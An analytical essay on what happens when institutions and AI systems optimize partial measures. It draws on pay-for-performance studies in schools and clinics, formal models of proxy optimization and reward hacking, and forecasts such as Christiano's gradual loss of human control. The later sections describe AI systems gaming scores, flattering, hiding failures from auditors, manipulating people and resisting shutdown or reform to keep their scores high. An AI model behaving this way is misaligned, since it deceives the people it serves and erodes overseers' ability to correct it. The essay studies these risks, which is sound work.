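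In the first year, 22 of the 23 rewarded kinds of care rose above their projections. The largest gains, of more than 30 percentage points, were in recording whether patients smoked, which is easy to do but also easy to forget. Unrewarded care stayed on trend overall that year, but by the third year unrewarded tests and measurements were 5.6 percent below projection and unrewarded prescribing had also slipped, changes that a one-year evaluation would have missed.

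Most of this care was still improving. In 2002–03, practices had a recent cholesterol reading for 31 percent of patients with peripheral arterial disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. By 2006–07 the figure was 54 percent, below the 64 percent projected from the earlier trend. The patients who lost out were those who would have been tested if that trend had continued.

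That assumption is very uncertain, because six of the rewarded kinds of care had also fallen below their projected rates by the third year, and a lack of reward can't explain that. Some had come so close to 100 percent that they had little room to improve. Cholesterol testing for arterial disease had plenty of room, but its rate had almost doubled in the two years before 2002–03, and that growth might have slowed anyway.

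More than a decade later, Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, reviewed 30 studies of the scheme and found only one, by Doran and colleagues, that tracked care the scheme had never rewarded. In their summary, performance on the typical unrewarded item was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected after three years. They also cite a survey in which patients reported slightly worse continuity of care after the scheme began.

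Other findings in the review are more favourable. Some practices began recording health risks and offering advice on quitting smoking even for patients whose care earned them nothing extra. By the third year, hospital admissions that good primary care can prevent had fallen about 8 percent more for conditions in the scheme than for other conditions. Doctors were not paid directly for reducing admissions, so the fall suggests that at least some of the improvement was real. But other policies changed over the same period, and deaths from the targeted conditions did not fall faster than expected from trends in other countries.

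Officials later dropped many of the targets, and Scotland abandoned the payments altogether in 2016. Three years after a target ended, recorded care was typically 12.8 points lower than expected. Some practices may have stopped recording care they still gave. But Ho and colleagues also suggest that the payments may have weakened doctors' own motivation to keep standards up, in which case ending a target would not return a clinic to where it was before.

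The strongest claim of harm comes from American nursing homes. Under the Nursing Home Quality Initiative, the government began publishing scores for some aspects of each home's care. Lu's *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (2012) found that homes then improved on the published aspects and got worse on the unpublished ones. Homes did not appear to cut the resources they put into quality, which suggests that they redirected existing effort. Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?* found the same pattern in nonprofit homes, so the profit motive is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

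*Does information matter* raises doubts about how much effect the scores had. Some states published them early as a pilot, so the study could compare homes with and without published scores over the same period. It found little overall effect on either the quality of care or people's choice of home, though homes facing more competition did improve more. Lu, by contrast, found that people did respond to the scores. The pilot study does not refute Lu's main finding, because it did not compare the aspects of care covered by the published scores with those left out. But if most homes had little to gain from better scores, they had less reason to neglect other care to get them.

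### Tasks that compete and tasks that overlap

In a 1991 model, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that rewarding one task can lower effort on another if the two compete for time, or raise it if they support each other. Kenyan teachers had time to spare. They were absent from school about 20 percent of the time, and many of those present drank tea in the staff room during lessons. They could add preparation sessions without giving up any lessons, which may explain why the prizes did no visible harm. Doctors in the UK had less spare time, and their computers prompted them about the rewarded items during consultations.

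Spare time can prevent harm to unrewarded subjects, but it doesn't explain why they would improve. In India, they probably improved because the skills overlapped. A child who reads well can learn more from a science textbook, and one good at arithmetic can understand a table of rainfall. Chicago rewarded the same two skills, and its science and social studies scores also rose, though by much less. Better reading may have helped pupils in science and social studies even while teachers spent less time on those subjects.

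The results for English doctors also fit this explanation. Seven of the nine unrewarded tests and measurements were blood tests, and all seven fell significantly below projection. The other two were blood pressure readings for adults aged 25 to 44, which stayed on trend, and weight records for patients with osteoarthritis, which finished about 12 points above trend. Staff who already weigh some patients for a reward can easily weigh others, while a blood test requires a sample and a laboratory. However, this pattern involves only nine items, and it may also have arisen because use of most of the blood tests had been rising quickly before the scheme, which made their projections harder to meet.

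The design of the reward may also matter. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that weak prizes shared by a whole school encourage low-effort ways to raise scores, while strong individual bonuses might make it worthwhile to teach better. Results from India partly support this, since group and individual bonuses worked equally well in the first year but individual bonuses worked better in the second. The Indian tests also included questions about concepts, so teachers had less to gain from drilling pupils in set answers.

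### Goods that somebody measured after all

The US government has officially used the held-out measure. In the 1990s, Kentucky and Texas reported much larger gains on their own exams than on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test given to a sample of pupils. According to Education Next, this gap is one reason the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required states to consider the federal results alongside their own. Ho and colleagues similarly recommend judging payment schemes by independent measurements instead of the figures that clinics submit to get paid.

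A second measure can reveal a loss only if someone has a way to collect the data for it. In Kenya the charity had to write its own exams, send observers into classrooms and ask children about their homework. Doran and colleagues relied on what doctors had already recorded. They began with 428 possible indicators of good care and kept 42, partly because practices' electronic records lacked the data for many of the others. They also found no suitable unrewarded indicator of patients' health, such as whether treatment had brought blood pressure under control, so every unrewarded indicator in their study was a test or a prescription.

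None of those items shows whether a doctor listened. In the interview studies that Ho and colleagues cite, many practice staff said the targets left them with less attention for patients' own concerns. These reports are useful because staff can notice changes that their records do not capture. But staff who dislike targets may blame them for problems with other causes, and the interviews cannot show how much attention patients lost.

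The measured losses are also a poor guide to the size of any unmeasured ones. A colleague may notice from the records that a doctor has skipped a cholesterol test, so neglect could be worse where no record would reveal it. But many doctors listen carefully because they think good doctors do, and paying them for blood pressure readings may not change that. The small losses in Doran's study fit either possibility, and we cannot tell from India's better science scores whether the children there had less time to play.

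## Mathematical models of optimizing a partial measure

An empirical study can detect a loss only in goods that somebody measured. A mathematical model can also show losses in goods that nobody in the model can measure, because its author stipulates what every good is worth. But its results depend on its assumptions, so for each model it helps to ask which assumption produces the loss and whether real schools, clinics or AI systems satisfy it.

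### Paying for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) is the source of the idea that tasks can compete with or support each other, which helped explain the results from Kenya and India. In their model, an agent divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can pay only for measurable results. Their main example is a teacher who teaches both basic skills, which a test can measure, and higher-order thinking, which they assume no test can.

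If the test measures basic skills without error, the best bonus for an extra hour spent on them is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × d

Here B₁ is the value of one more hour on basic skills, B₂ is the value of one more hour on thinking, and d is the number of hours on thinking that the teacher gives up for each extra hour on basic skills. Suppose B₁ and B₂ are both 1. If d is one half, the bonus should be one half. If every extra hour on basic skills comes out of the time for thinking, d is 1 and the bonus should be zero, even though the employer has a perfect test of basic skills. If the two kinds of teaching support each other, d is negative and the bonus should be larger than B₁.

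Holmström and Milgrom use a similar argument to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. A homeowner can easily tell whether the builder is late, but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose a job done without any care is worthless, and the builder will work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee. The builder doesn't mind how those hours are divided, so divides them as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds even a tiny bonus for speed, an hour spent on speed pays more than an hour spent on care, so the builder puts every hour into speed. The fixed fee is therefore better, even if the builder doesn't mind risk, whereas earlier theories had explained weak incentives by workers' dislike of risk.

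The builder switches abruptly only because they don't care how their hours are divided. A builder who takes pride in the work would take less care in order to earn a bonus, but would still take some. The fixed fee also works only if the builder is willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

Ownership can also solve the problem. At the time, fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 percent of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants in the same chains typically received no bonus for sales or profit. Holmström and Milgrom explain this difference by the difficulty of measuring whether someone is looking after a business. A manager with a large sales bonus could run the restaurant down at the company's expense, but a franchisee who did so would lose their own money.

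### A worked example

Suppose an agent has 10 units of effort to divide between two goods, and each good is worth the square root of the effort spent on it. The best division is 5 and 5, which makes each good worth 2.24, for a total of 4.47.

Now suppose an evaluator scores only one of the goods, and the agent gives the unscored good half its true weight. The agent then maximizes √e₁ + ½√e₂, where e₁ is the effort spent on the scored good and e₂ the effort spent on the other. This sum is largest when a small amount of extra effort would add equally to either term, which happens when e₁ is four times e₂. The agent therefore spends 8 units on the scored good and 2 on the other.

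| | Even division | Division under the score |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 5 and 5 | 8 and 2 |
| Scored good | 2.24 | 2.83 |
| Unscored good | 2.24 | 1.41 |
| Total | 4.47 | 4.24 |

The score rises by 26 percent while the total falls by 5 percent, and nobody has falsified a record or gamed a rule.

The loss depends on how much the agent neglects the unscored good. An agent that gives this good nine-tenths of its true weight loses almost nothing, but one that gives it no weight spends all 10 units on the scored good, and the total falls to 3.16. This may partly explain why the studies of schools and clinics found small losses, since most teachers and doctors presumably still cared about their unrewarded work.

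The amount of effort available also matters. An agent with the same bias but 25 units of effort would spend 20 on the scored good and 5 on the unscored good, producing 2.24 of the latter, as much as the unbiased agent produced with 10 units of effort. So if AI greatly increases the work an institution can do, the institution could neglect a good and still provide at least as much of it as before.

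### Why uncounted features fall to their minimum

More effort offers no such protection in the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, because their agent gives uncounted goods no weight at all. They describe the world as a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about, and make these assumptions:

- People prefer more of each feature, other things being equal.
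- Every feature uses up limited resources, so raising any of them brings the world closer to a limit.
- Each feature has a lowest possible level.
- The proxy leaves out at least one feature, and it rises whenever a feature that it counts rises.
- The agent keeps improving the proxy until it reaches the highest score that resources allow.

They prove that if this process settles on a final state, every uncounted feature is at its lowest possible level there. If an uncounted feature were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly, which would free resources without lowering the score. Spending those resources on a counted feature would then raise the score. This is impossible, because the final state already has the highest possible score.

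The proof does not show what the uncounted features are worth. It would apply equally to friendship and office clutter if both used up resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that the final state may not be bad.

A hypothetical website that recommends content illustrates the harmful case. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If none can fall below zero, the best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that counts only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.14. In a simulation, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls, whichever two features the designers choose to count.

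In their second theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level, under two conditions. An uncounted feature must be able to fall low enough, and, for every level of value, the states that resources allow and that are at least that good must form a compact set. Compactness here means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level.

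### When optimization is worse than doing nothing

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), argues that this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. In his example, people care about happiness, x, and beauty, y. True value is x + y, neither can fall below zero, and resources impose the limit

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each further unit of happiness or beauty therefore uses up twice as much of the limit as the one before. The best result is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If the proxy counts only happiness, the agent ends with no beauty and as much happiness as the limit allows. Zero beauty still uses 2⁰ = 1 of the limit of 20, which leaves 2ˣ = 19, so happiness and the total are both about 4.25.

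Whether this is harmful depends on the initial state of the world. The table is based on the assumption that the agent uses up spare resources before it reduces beauty.

| Starting point | Value at the start | Highest value on the way | Value at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

From (3, 3), the agent leaves the world worse off than if it had done nothing. From (2, 2), it can raise happiness from 2 to 4 without reducing beauty, but it then gives up both units of beauty for another quarter of a unit of happiness. This loses most of the initial gain, though the world is still slightly better off than at the start.

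The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it is too weak to explain why only one ends in harm. In the case that starts from (2, 2), the lower limit of zero on beauty prevents harm.

The condition is too strong because it excludes any measure of value with a lower bound, and proxies can surely cause harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth replaces x + y with a formula that ranks every state in the same order but keeps the values between 0 and 1. The agent behaves exactly as before and the outcome is still far from the best one, but the condition now fails because someone could move forever in some directions without reaching a state with a value below 0.

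Neth proposes two replacements, Minimal Balance and Actual Balance. Minimal Balance holds if every best possible state has some uncounted feature above its minimum. The agent's final state, which has every uncounted feature at its minimum, then cannot be one of the best. Actual Balance holds if some uncounted feature is above its minimum today and every possible state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than today's. In that case, optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

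Minimal Balance holds at both starting points, because the best state contains 3.32 of beauty. Actual Balance holds only at (3, 3), because a world without beauty can be worth at most 4.25, which is less than the value of (3, 3), 6, but more than the value of the other starting point, 4.

These conditions also assume less about "true value". Actual Balance requires only that people can judge whether a state is better or worse than the present one, not by how much, so someone who doubts that value is a quantity can still accept it.

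The argument depends mostly on Actual Balance, however. The theorem establishes that uncounted features fall to their minimum, and Actual Balance adds that this would be worse than the present. Whether it holds for a particular good is an empirical question. The theorem also describes only the end of the process, and Neth notes that it doesn't show how quickly the process gets there. An English clinic that misses some blood tests in the third year of a payment scheme is very far from the highest score that resources allow.

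### AI agents with more tools

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model of competing tasks to AI. Reward hacking means raising a score without doing what the designers intended. In their model an AI agent divides a fixed amount of effort among many dimensions of quality, only some of which an evaluator scores. A number λ, between 0 and 1, describes how far the score, as opposed to the designers' real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. For each dimension they define a distortion index, which is the weight the agent gives it divided by its true weight:

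- For a scored dimension, D = λ × (r / w) + (1 − λ).
- For an unscored dimension, D = 1 − λ.

Here r is the dimension's weight in the score and w is its true weight. In the worked example above, λ is one half, and r equals w for the scored good and 0 for the unscored one, so their indexes are 1 and one half. Wang and Huang prove that unscored dimensions, which always have the lowest index, never get more effort than they should. Designers can often calculate r from the program that scores an AI system's outputs during training, so they could use the index to predict some faults before releasing the system. For instance, they could predict flattery if the program rewards pleasing answers too much relative to accurate ones.

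Wang and Huang also treat an index of 1 as the dividing line between too little effort on a scored dimension and too much. The worked example contradicts this, because the scored good has an index of exactly 1 but gets 8 units of effort when it should get 5. Whether a dimension gets too much or too little effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other dimensions.

Their most striking claim is that evaluation covers less and less as agents gain tools, such as a web browser or access to a database. Each tool adds something to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. With T tools, and a fraction α of the pairs interacting, the number of things to check is at least

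N = T + α × T(T − 1) / 2

If every pair of tools interacts, an evaluator has to check each tool and each pair, which makes 55 checks for 10 tools and 5,050 for 100. An evaluator who can run five checks per tool covers 91 percent of them with 10 tools but only 10 percent with 100. Coverage shrinks towards zero whenever the number of checks the evaluator can run grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang expect this to be normal, because connecting a new tool takes about the same effort each time, while testing it with all the existing tools takes more effort each time.

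This result depends heavily on the assumption that a fixed fraction of pairs interact. If each new tool interacts with only ten others, the number of things to check grows in proportion to the number of tools, and a budget that grows at the same rate can cover them. Wang and Huang argue that tools which never interact would be of little use together, but each tool could still interact with only a few others. They also assume that every check uses some minimum amount of the budget, so the result would weaken if automation kept lowering that amount. They count dimensions without weighting them by importance, although most of the 5,050 might hardly matter.

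They consider whether an evaluator could avoid the problem by giving the whole task one overall score, and reply that a single score covers only one dimension. But total value in the worked example is also a single number, and an agent that maximized it would divide its effort perfectly. An overall score causes trouble when it weights parts of the task wrongly, not because it is a single number.

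Even if coverage does shrink, the damage need not grow, contrary to Wang and Huang's claim. Suppose there are 100 equally valuable goods, each worth the square root of the effort spent on it. The table shows the share of the best possible total value lost under two kinds of agent.

| Goods scored | Agent gives unscored goods half weight | Agent gives unscored goods no weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.1% | 29% |
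| 10 | 3.5% | 68% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 90% |

If the agent gives unscored goods half weight, the loss shrinks as the evaluator scores fewer goods, because the agent spreads nearly all its effort evenly over the many unscored ones. The loss becomes very large if the agent gives them no weight. The loss therefore depends more on how the agent treats unscored goods than on how many goods the evaluator scores.

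### Proxies that are almost right

A proxy can go wrong even if it leaves out no features. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that agree with human values almost everywhere. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a collision. An agent that agreed with them about the first three settings but valued the collision at 1 would choose the collision.

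Cross and colleagues prove that in worlds that vary continuously, however small the disagreement allowed between a proxy and the true objective, some proxy within that margin would lead a strong enough optimizer to the worst possible outcome. They also show that a proxy can count every feature and still fail if it trades them off wrongly. A restaurant's agent might value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. They emphasise that they have shown only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

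Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimate how much information designers would need to supply to make a fixed objective safe for a very capable agent. The amount is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designers must list before one turns out to be achievable. They suggest that this could run to millions or billions of terabytes. But the basic theorem assumes that knowing whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other, whereas people and AI systems generalise all the time. The researchers extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the requirement would remain huge, though they leave other kinds of generalisation to future work.

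### When the loss does not occur, or shows itself

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, notes that optimizing a proxy more strongly does not always reduce true performance, and that the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. The models suggest several situations in which uncounted goods survive or their loss becomes obvious.

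One is when effort on a counted good also benefits an uncounted one. Suppose that in the worked example each unit of effort on the scored good also helps the unscored good as much as half a unit of direct effort would. An agent that cares only about the score will put all 10 units into the scored good. This produces 3.16 of the scored good and 2.24 of the unscored good, the same amount of the unscored good as the even division produced before. No other division would give a higher total. The science gains in India may have happened in a similar way. Wang and Huang accept that such overlap reduces the loss, but they expect some loss to remain wherever the overlap is incomplete.

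A proxy can also be harmless because it measures what matters most. Neth gives an example where people can have any combination of x and y that totals at most 5, and true value is x + 2y. Since y uses the same resources as x and is worth twice as much, the best plan is to produce only y. An agent that maximizes y therefore does what people would want, even though x falls to its minimum.

A high minimum limits the damage too. If beauty could not fall below 2 in the example of happiness and beauty, an agent that started at (3, 3) would stop at (4, 2), where the total would still be 6. Some minimums are facts of nature and need no enforcement, but a legal minimum, such as a limit on class sizes, works only if an inspector can tell when someone has broken it.

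Finally, some unmeasured goods help produce the measured one. The theorem about minimums assumes that every unmeasured feature competes for resources, which is false of soil that grows timber or of a machine that needs oil. Holmström and Milgrom describe workers paid by the piece who neglect shared equipment. Output rises for a while, and then the machines break down. An agent that plans far enough ahead would maintain such goods to keep its score high. One that doesn't will damage them, but its score will eventually fall as a result, as timber yields did when second crops of pine grew poorly in South Australia. Damage to goods that contribute nothing to the score does not lower it, so the score can't be used to detect that damage.

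### Remedies and what they require

One remedy is to divide the tasks between people. Holmström and Milgrom show that when two people share a set of tasks, it is best to give the easily measured ones to one person and the hard-to-measure ones to the other. A school could pay one teacher a bonus for basic skills and another a fixed salary to teach thinking. The school would need to know which tasks are hard to measure, but wouldn't have to measure them. The tasks must also be separable, and some aren't. A doctor can't easily hand the listening part of a consultation to a colleague. Someone also has to decide how many hours each job should get, which means judging what the unmeasured work is worth.

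Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an agent that must leave every uncounted feature as it found it. If the proxy also values the counted features correctly, any rise in the proxy is a real gain. From (3, 3), such an agent would raise happiness to 3.58 and leave beauty at 3, for a total of 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. However, it is difficult to make an agent avoid changing a long list of things that nobody has written down.

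They also consider changing the proxy as circumstances change. They define each feature's sensitivity as the extra value gained by devoting slightly more resources to it. At (4, 2), where happiness is plentiful and takes more resources to increase, devoting resources to beauty adds four times as much value as devoting them to happiness. People should then tell the agent to pursue beauty until the two sensitivities are equal, which happens at 3.32 of each feature. For this to work, the agent must not waste resources, and it must change the world slowly enough for people to respond. If the agent might waste resources, the only guaranteed way to avoid harm is to switch it off immediately, because it might destroy a great deal of an uncounted good for a tiny gain in the score.

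Neth objects that calculating sensitivities requires measuring both the features and true value, and that anyone who could do that would have little need for a proxy. Using several proxies at once helps somewhat, but they may all leave out the same unmeasurable feature.

A less demanding remedy, which Neth calls "chill optimization", is to pursue the best available proxy and stop when things start getting worse. People only need to know whether life is getting better or worse overall, not how valuable anything is. Someone who started at (2, 2) and did this could stop at (4, 2), with a total of 6 instead of 4.25.

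Marklund and colleagues prove a related result that they call Goldilocks' Law. Even when designers can supply very little information about what they value, some proxy, optimized to a limited degree, would improve on the starting point. Developers already limit optimization by ending training early or by keeping a system close to an earlier version of itself. But the theorem doesn't specify the right amount of optimization, and too little gives up benefits the system could have provided.

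Knowing when to stop is hard in practice because harm can arrive late, as it did in the English clinics, or have several possible causes, as the food shortages in Tanzania did. Institutions may also have legal reasons to keep pursuing a target after people have noticed the harm.

People can sometimes recognise harm without a measure, as Tanzanian farmers did when they refused to move to bad sites. Such warnings help only if someone can still act on them. The remedies proposed by Neth and by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell depend, as they point out, on people being able to redirect the system or switch it off. If human control is one of the features the measure leaves out, optimization could gradually remove people's ability to stop it.

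## Forecasts of AI institutions that pursue what can be measured

Several writers have forecast that AI will gradually take away people's ability to notice that life is getting worse, or to redirect the systems responsible. Their arguments are about companies, police forces and governments rather than the abstract features in the mathematical models, so they are easier to picture but harder to prove.

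### Christiano's scenario

The best-known forecast is Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which begins with a voter called Bob. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works, or model Bob's behaviour and search for a message that should work. Neither method helps a friend who wants Bob to work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Alice's effect on society would take years to appear and is hard to measure, so the friend has to understand the question instead of experimenting.

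Christiano gives five pairs of goals to illustrate the difference.

| Easier to measure | Harder to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Increasing their knowledge of the world |
| Raising someone's reported life satisfaction | Helping them live a good life |
| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing someone's wealth on paper | Increasing their effective control over resources |

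Organisations already find easily measured goals easier to pursue than other goals. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, because developers can use it to try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that score well. At present people steer society largely by thinking and talking about the future they want. He predicts that this kind of reasoning will gradually lose influence to strategies refined by trial and error, until easily measured goals determine where society goes.

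A measure and the goal it stands for may improve together at first. For example, a police force that prevents burglaries also receives fewer reports of them. Eventually, Christiano suggests, law enforcement will reduce complaints by suppressing them, hiding its failures and giving people a false sense of security. Companies that pursue profit will go from serving customers to manipulating them and capturing regulators. Investors who want to improve the world with their profits will have advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. Legislators will pass laws that seem to solve problems, while voters become less able to see the problems.

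Much of this is gaming or falsification, which an auditor could in principle catch, but Christiano expects auditors to fail eventually. For a while, he thinks, people will notice bad proxies and replace them, or ban the worst abuses. But he expects the system to become too complex for anyone to understand well enough to design repairs, so people will use trial and error for that too, judging each repair by some other easily measured result. In the end, he thinks, millions of AI systems will oppose large reforms that would lower their scores.

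He doubts there will be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Many people will vaguely sense a problem and support populist reforms, but the reforms will be badly aimed. A country that slows down will fall behind economically and militarily. Educated opinion will remain divided because people really will get richer for a while, and because the early stages will resemble familiar problems such as corporate lobbying. Good economic news won't settle the argument, because appearing prosperous is one of the easily measured goals the system pursues.

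Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes where such a process ends if nothing interrupts it, and Christiano gives a reason why nobody would stop it. He separates this scenario from the one in Part II of his essay, in which AI systems seek influence for themselves and a sudden breakdown follows.

In the discussion below *What failure looks like*, Christiano wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also thought the period he described might be short, perhaps only a year or two before far more drastic changes. If it is that short, a study that needs five years of data would finish too late to help.

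### What could make the loss permanent

A society that ends up with bad proxies could still go back to better ones. Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, asks why it might not, assuming that AI already does a large share of the economy's work. He proposes five mechanisms:

- Competition. A police chief may know that a cheap crime-prediction tool is biased. But reported crime would probably rise if the department stopped using it, and the chief's career would suffer.
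- Lobbying. People who profit from the systems will resist regulation. Clarke notes that Facebook spent $17 million on lobbying the US government in 2019.
- Genuine doubt. Defenders can point to clear figures, while critics may have only a vague sense that the world isn't as good as it could be.
- Dependence and lost skills. If AI does most medical and legal work, countries will close most of their medical and law schools, and few people will be able to take the work back.
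- Resistance. Switching off a system that keeps complaints low would let complaints rise, so a system that plans far enough ahead has a reason to prevent it.

Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people living there. British traders offered guns and metal tools for land, and each tribe had good reason to accept, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. The trade also made Māori richer at first, and about 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing it would bring more settlers. In 1848 the British bought more than 30 percent of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once established, they broke agreements about how they would use the land, confiscated more of it under an 1863 act, and fought wars to keep it. By 1872 the British had substantial influence over the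 country's future.

The story shows how people can lose control through a series of choices that each seemed sensible. It fits resistance by AI less well, because the British brought their own purposes, laws and army from abroad, whereas people build AI systems and choose what to train them for. The parallel would hold only if AI systems acquired goals that they defended against their makers, which is closer to Part II of Christiano's essay than to Part I.

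Clarke's other two precedents are climate change and the invention of farming. Early farmers may have been less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but they outnumbered and displaced them. After some generations, the farmers' descendants could no longer feed themselves by hunting and gathering. Like Scott, Clarke picked cases that fit, and he suggests that someone should look for cases in which the mechanisms failed. Damage to the ozone layer is one such case. Manufacturers of the chemicals responsible had competitors, lobbyists and customers who depended on refrigerators, and some manufacturers disputed the science. Governments nevertheless agreed in 1987 to cut production, and the treaty largely succeeded, partly because industry could develop substitutes.

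Competition, lobbying, doubt and dependence can delay a repair for decades, but none of them obviously prevents it permanently. YouTube's recommendation system originally maximized clicks, and the company later changed it to learn from user feedback as well, though that feedback is also a proxy. Billions of people were using the site by then, so dependence on a service doesn't rule out changing its goal. This was a comparatively easy case, because YouTube understood the fault, controlled the system and had a commercial reason to keep users satisfied. In a comment on Clarke's essay, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave dependence and resistance as his main reasons for expecting the problem to become permanent.

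It is even less clear how bad the result would be. Clarke's possibilities range from human extinction to a world much better than today's that still falls far short of what it could have been. He compares two existing systems that reward easily measured results. Academic researchers must publish to keep their jobs, which does some damage, but much good work continues. CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and officers' activity, led to widespread under-reporting. Clarke, drawing on a podcast, reports that New York's recorded crime fell by 80 percent, while officers put the real fall at about 40 percent. Even on the officers' estimate, half the recorded improvement was real, and people discovered that the rest was falsified.

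### Objections and replies

People have misapplied new optimization methods before without lasting harm. The mathematician George Dantzig, who invented a method for solving planning problems in the 1940s, later used it to choose his own diet. The computer's first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and followed a common-sense diet. His experience supports the view that people try a new tool on everything, see where it fails and stop using it there. However, Dantzig could check each diet before anyone ate it. An AI system that sets prices or assigns police patrols puts its decisions into effect as it makes them, and its mistakes may be much less obvious than the ones in Dantzig's diets.

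If the scenario is gradual, signs of it should also appear long before AI runs most of the economy. Sceptics saw few at the end of the 2010s. Defenders of the scenario could reply that AI then did very little of the economy's work, and that complaints about biased algorithms were an early example, because nobody had a good measure of fairness. The first reply gets weaker every year as AI does more of that work.

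It is also unclear why measurability deserves more attention than other areas where machine learning has been weak, such as learning from scarce data and telling cause from coincidence. Those weaknesses could distort society too, but better systems may overcome them, whereas developers will still need some way to score what a system does. Tobias Baumann, commenting on *What failure looks like*, objected that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that nothing about AI in general rules this out, but he was describing machine learning as people practise it, which largely means trying many things and doing more of what works. The forecast therefore depends on how developers train AI, and a method that reliably taught systems to do what people mean would remove much of its basis.

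Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that Part II of Christiano's essay was too vague about what the failing systems would be doing, and he lowered his confidence in it. Part I faces a similar difficulty. An AI system would need broad knowledge and long-term plans to hide police failures for years from journalists, victims and academic surveys. A system that capable might also be able to follow a loosely worded instruction such as "make this city safer". But training might produce a system that understands what people want and still does whatever its evaluators will rate highly, which differs from what people want whenever the evaluators are wrong.

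Whether that happens depends partly on how many measures developers have. Training requires a very large number of cheap scores. A city deciding whether to keep a system needs only an occasional verdict, so it can afford an evaluation that covers a whole year and costs thousands of times as much as a single training score. For example, it could train a police system on daily complaints and judge it by an annual survey of crime victims. The survey would serve as a held-out measure until developers began selecting systems for their survey results, which they would have strong reason to do.

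The pressure to hand over control may also be weaker than Christiano supposes. The largest technology companies have huge cash reserves, and governments closely regulate banks and hospitals. Politicians often ignore economists' advice on how to raise economic growth, which suggests they aren't obsessed with that easily measured goal. Christiano's argument doesn't require competition to intensify, though. If AI makes measurable goals easier to reach, the organisations that pursue them will grow faster than the rest and come to control more resources, even if most politicians pay no more attention to such goals than they do now.

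Carl Shulman, who studies risks from AI, thinks the long decline in this scenario would not last. In the discussion of Christiano's essay, he said he expects that people with fairly well-aligned AI, meaning AI that mostly tries to do what they want, would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo damage such as manipulation by click-maximizing websites. If they had already lost the power to do that, he thinks they would soon lose nearly everything else. Shah was similarly hopeful that people would use AI to improve their own reasoning.

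The commenter SoerenMind replied that partly aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when asked to repair alignment, so people could rely on them only when people could check their solutions. SoerenMind argued that if checking were that easy, supervising the original systems would have been easy too. That last claim is slightly too strong, because checking a finished repair can be much easier than supervising everything a system does, just as a mathematician can check a proof they could never have found. The disagreement therefore depends on whether repairs to institutions are more like proofs or more like Bob's vote, where nobody can quickly tell whether the answer was right.

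### Institutions that no longer need people

In Christiano's forecast, institutions go wrong because they pursue the wrong measures. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even if nobody had set a bad target, institutions might stop serving people if they no longer needed them. People steer institutions by voting, buying and protesting, but institutions also serve people because they cannot function without them. A company needs workers and has to offer them something in return. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate if it treats them badly enough. Culture also depends on people to pass on the songs and ideas they find worthwhile.

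AI could take over all these roles without any AI system plotting against anyone, and each replacement might be a reasonable decision. Companies that earn their money from AI would need workers less and have more money to spend on influencing laws. A government that taxed those companies would depend less on its citizens' goodwill. AI-written news and entertainment could make the new arrangement seem normal. People usually use power in one part of life to defend themselves in another, as when voters restrain employers, but that gets harder if they are losing power everywhere at once.

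Tanzania's government needed the food grown by the farmers it had moved into villages, so it could not ignore the shortages that followed. If automated farms supplied the food, that safeguard would disappear, and a government could make the same mistake without suffering for it. Being needed protects people even when official figures are wrong, because the protection does not depend on measurement.

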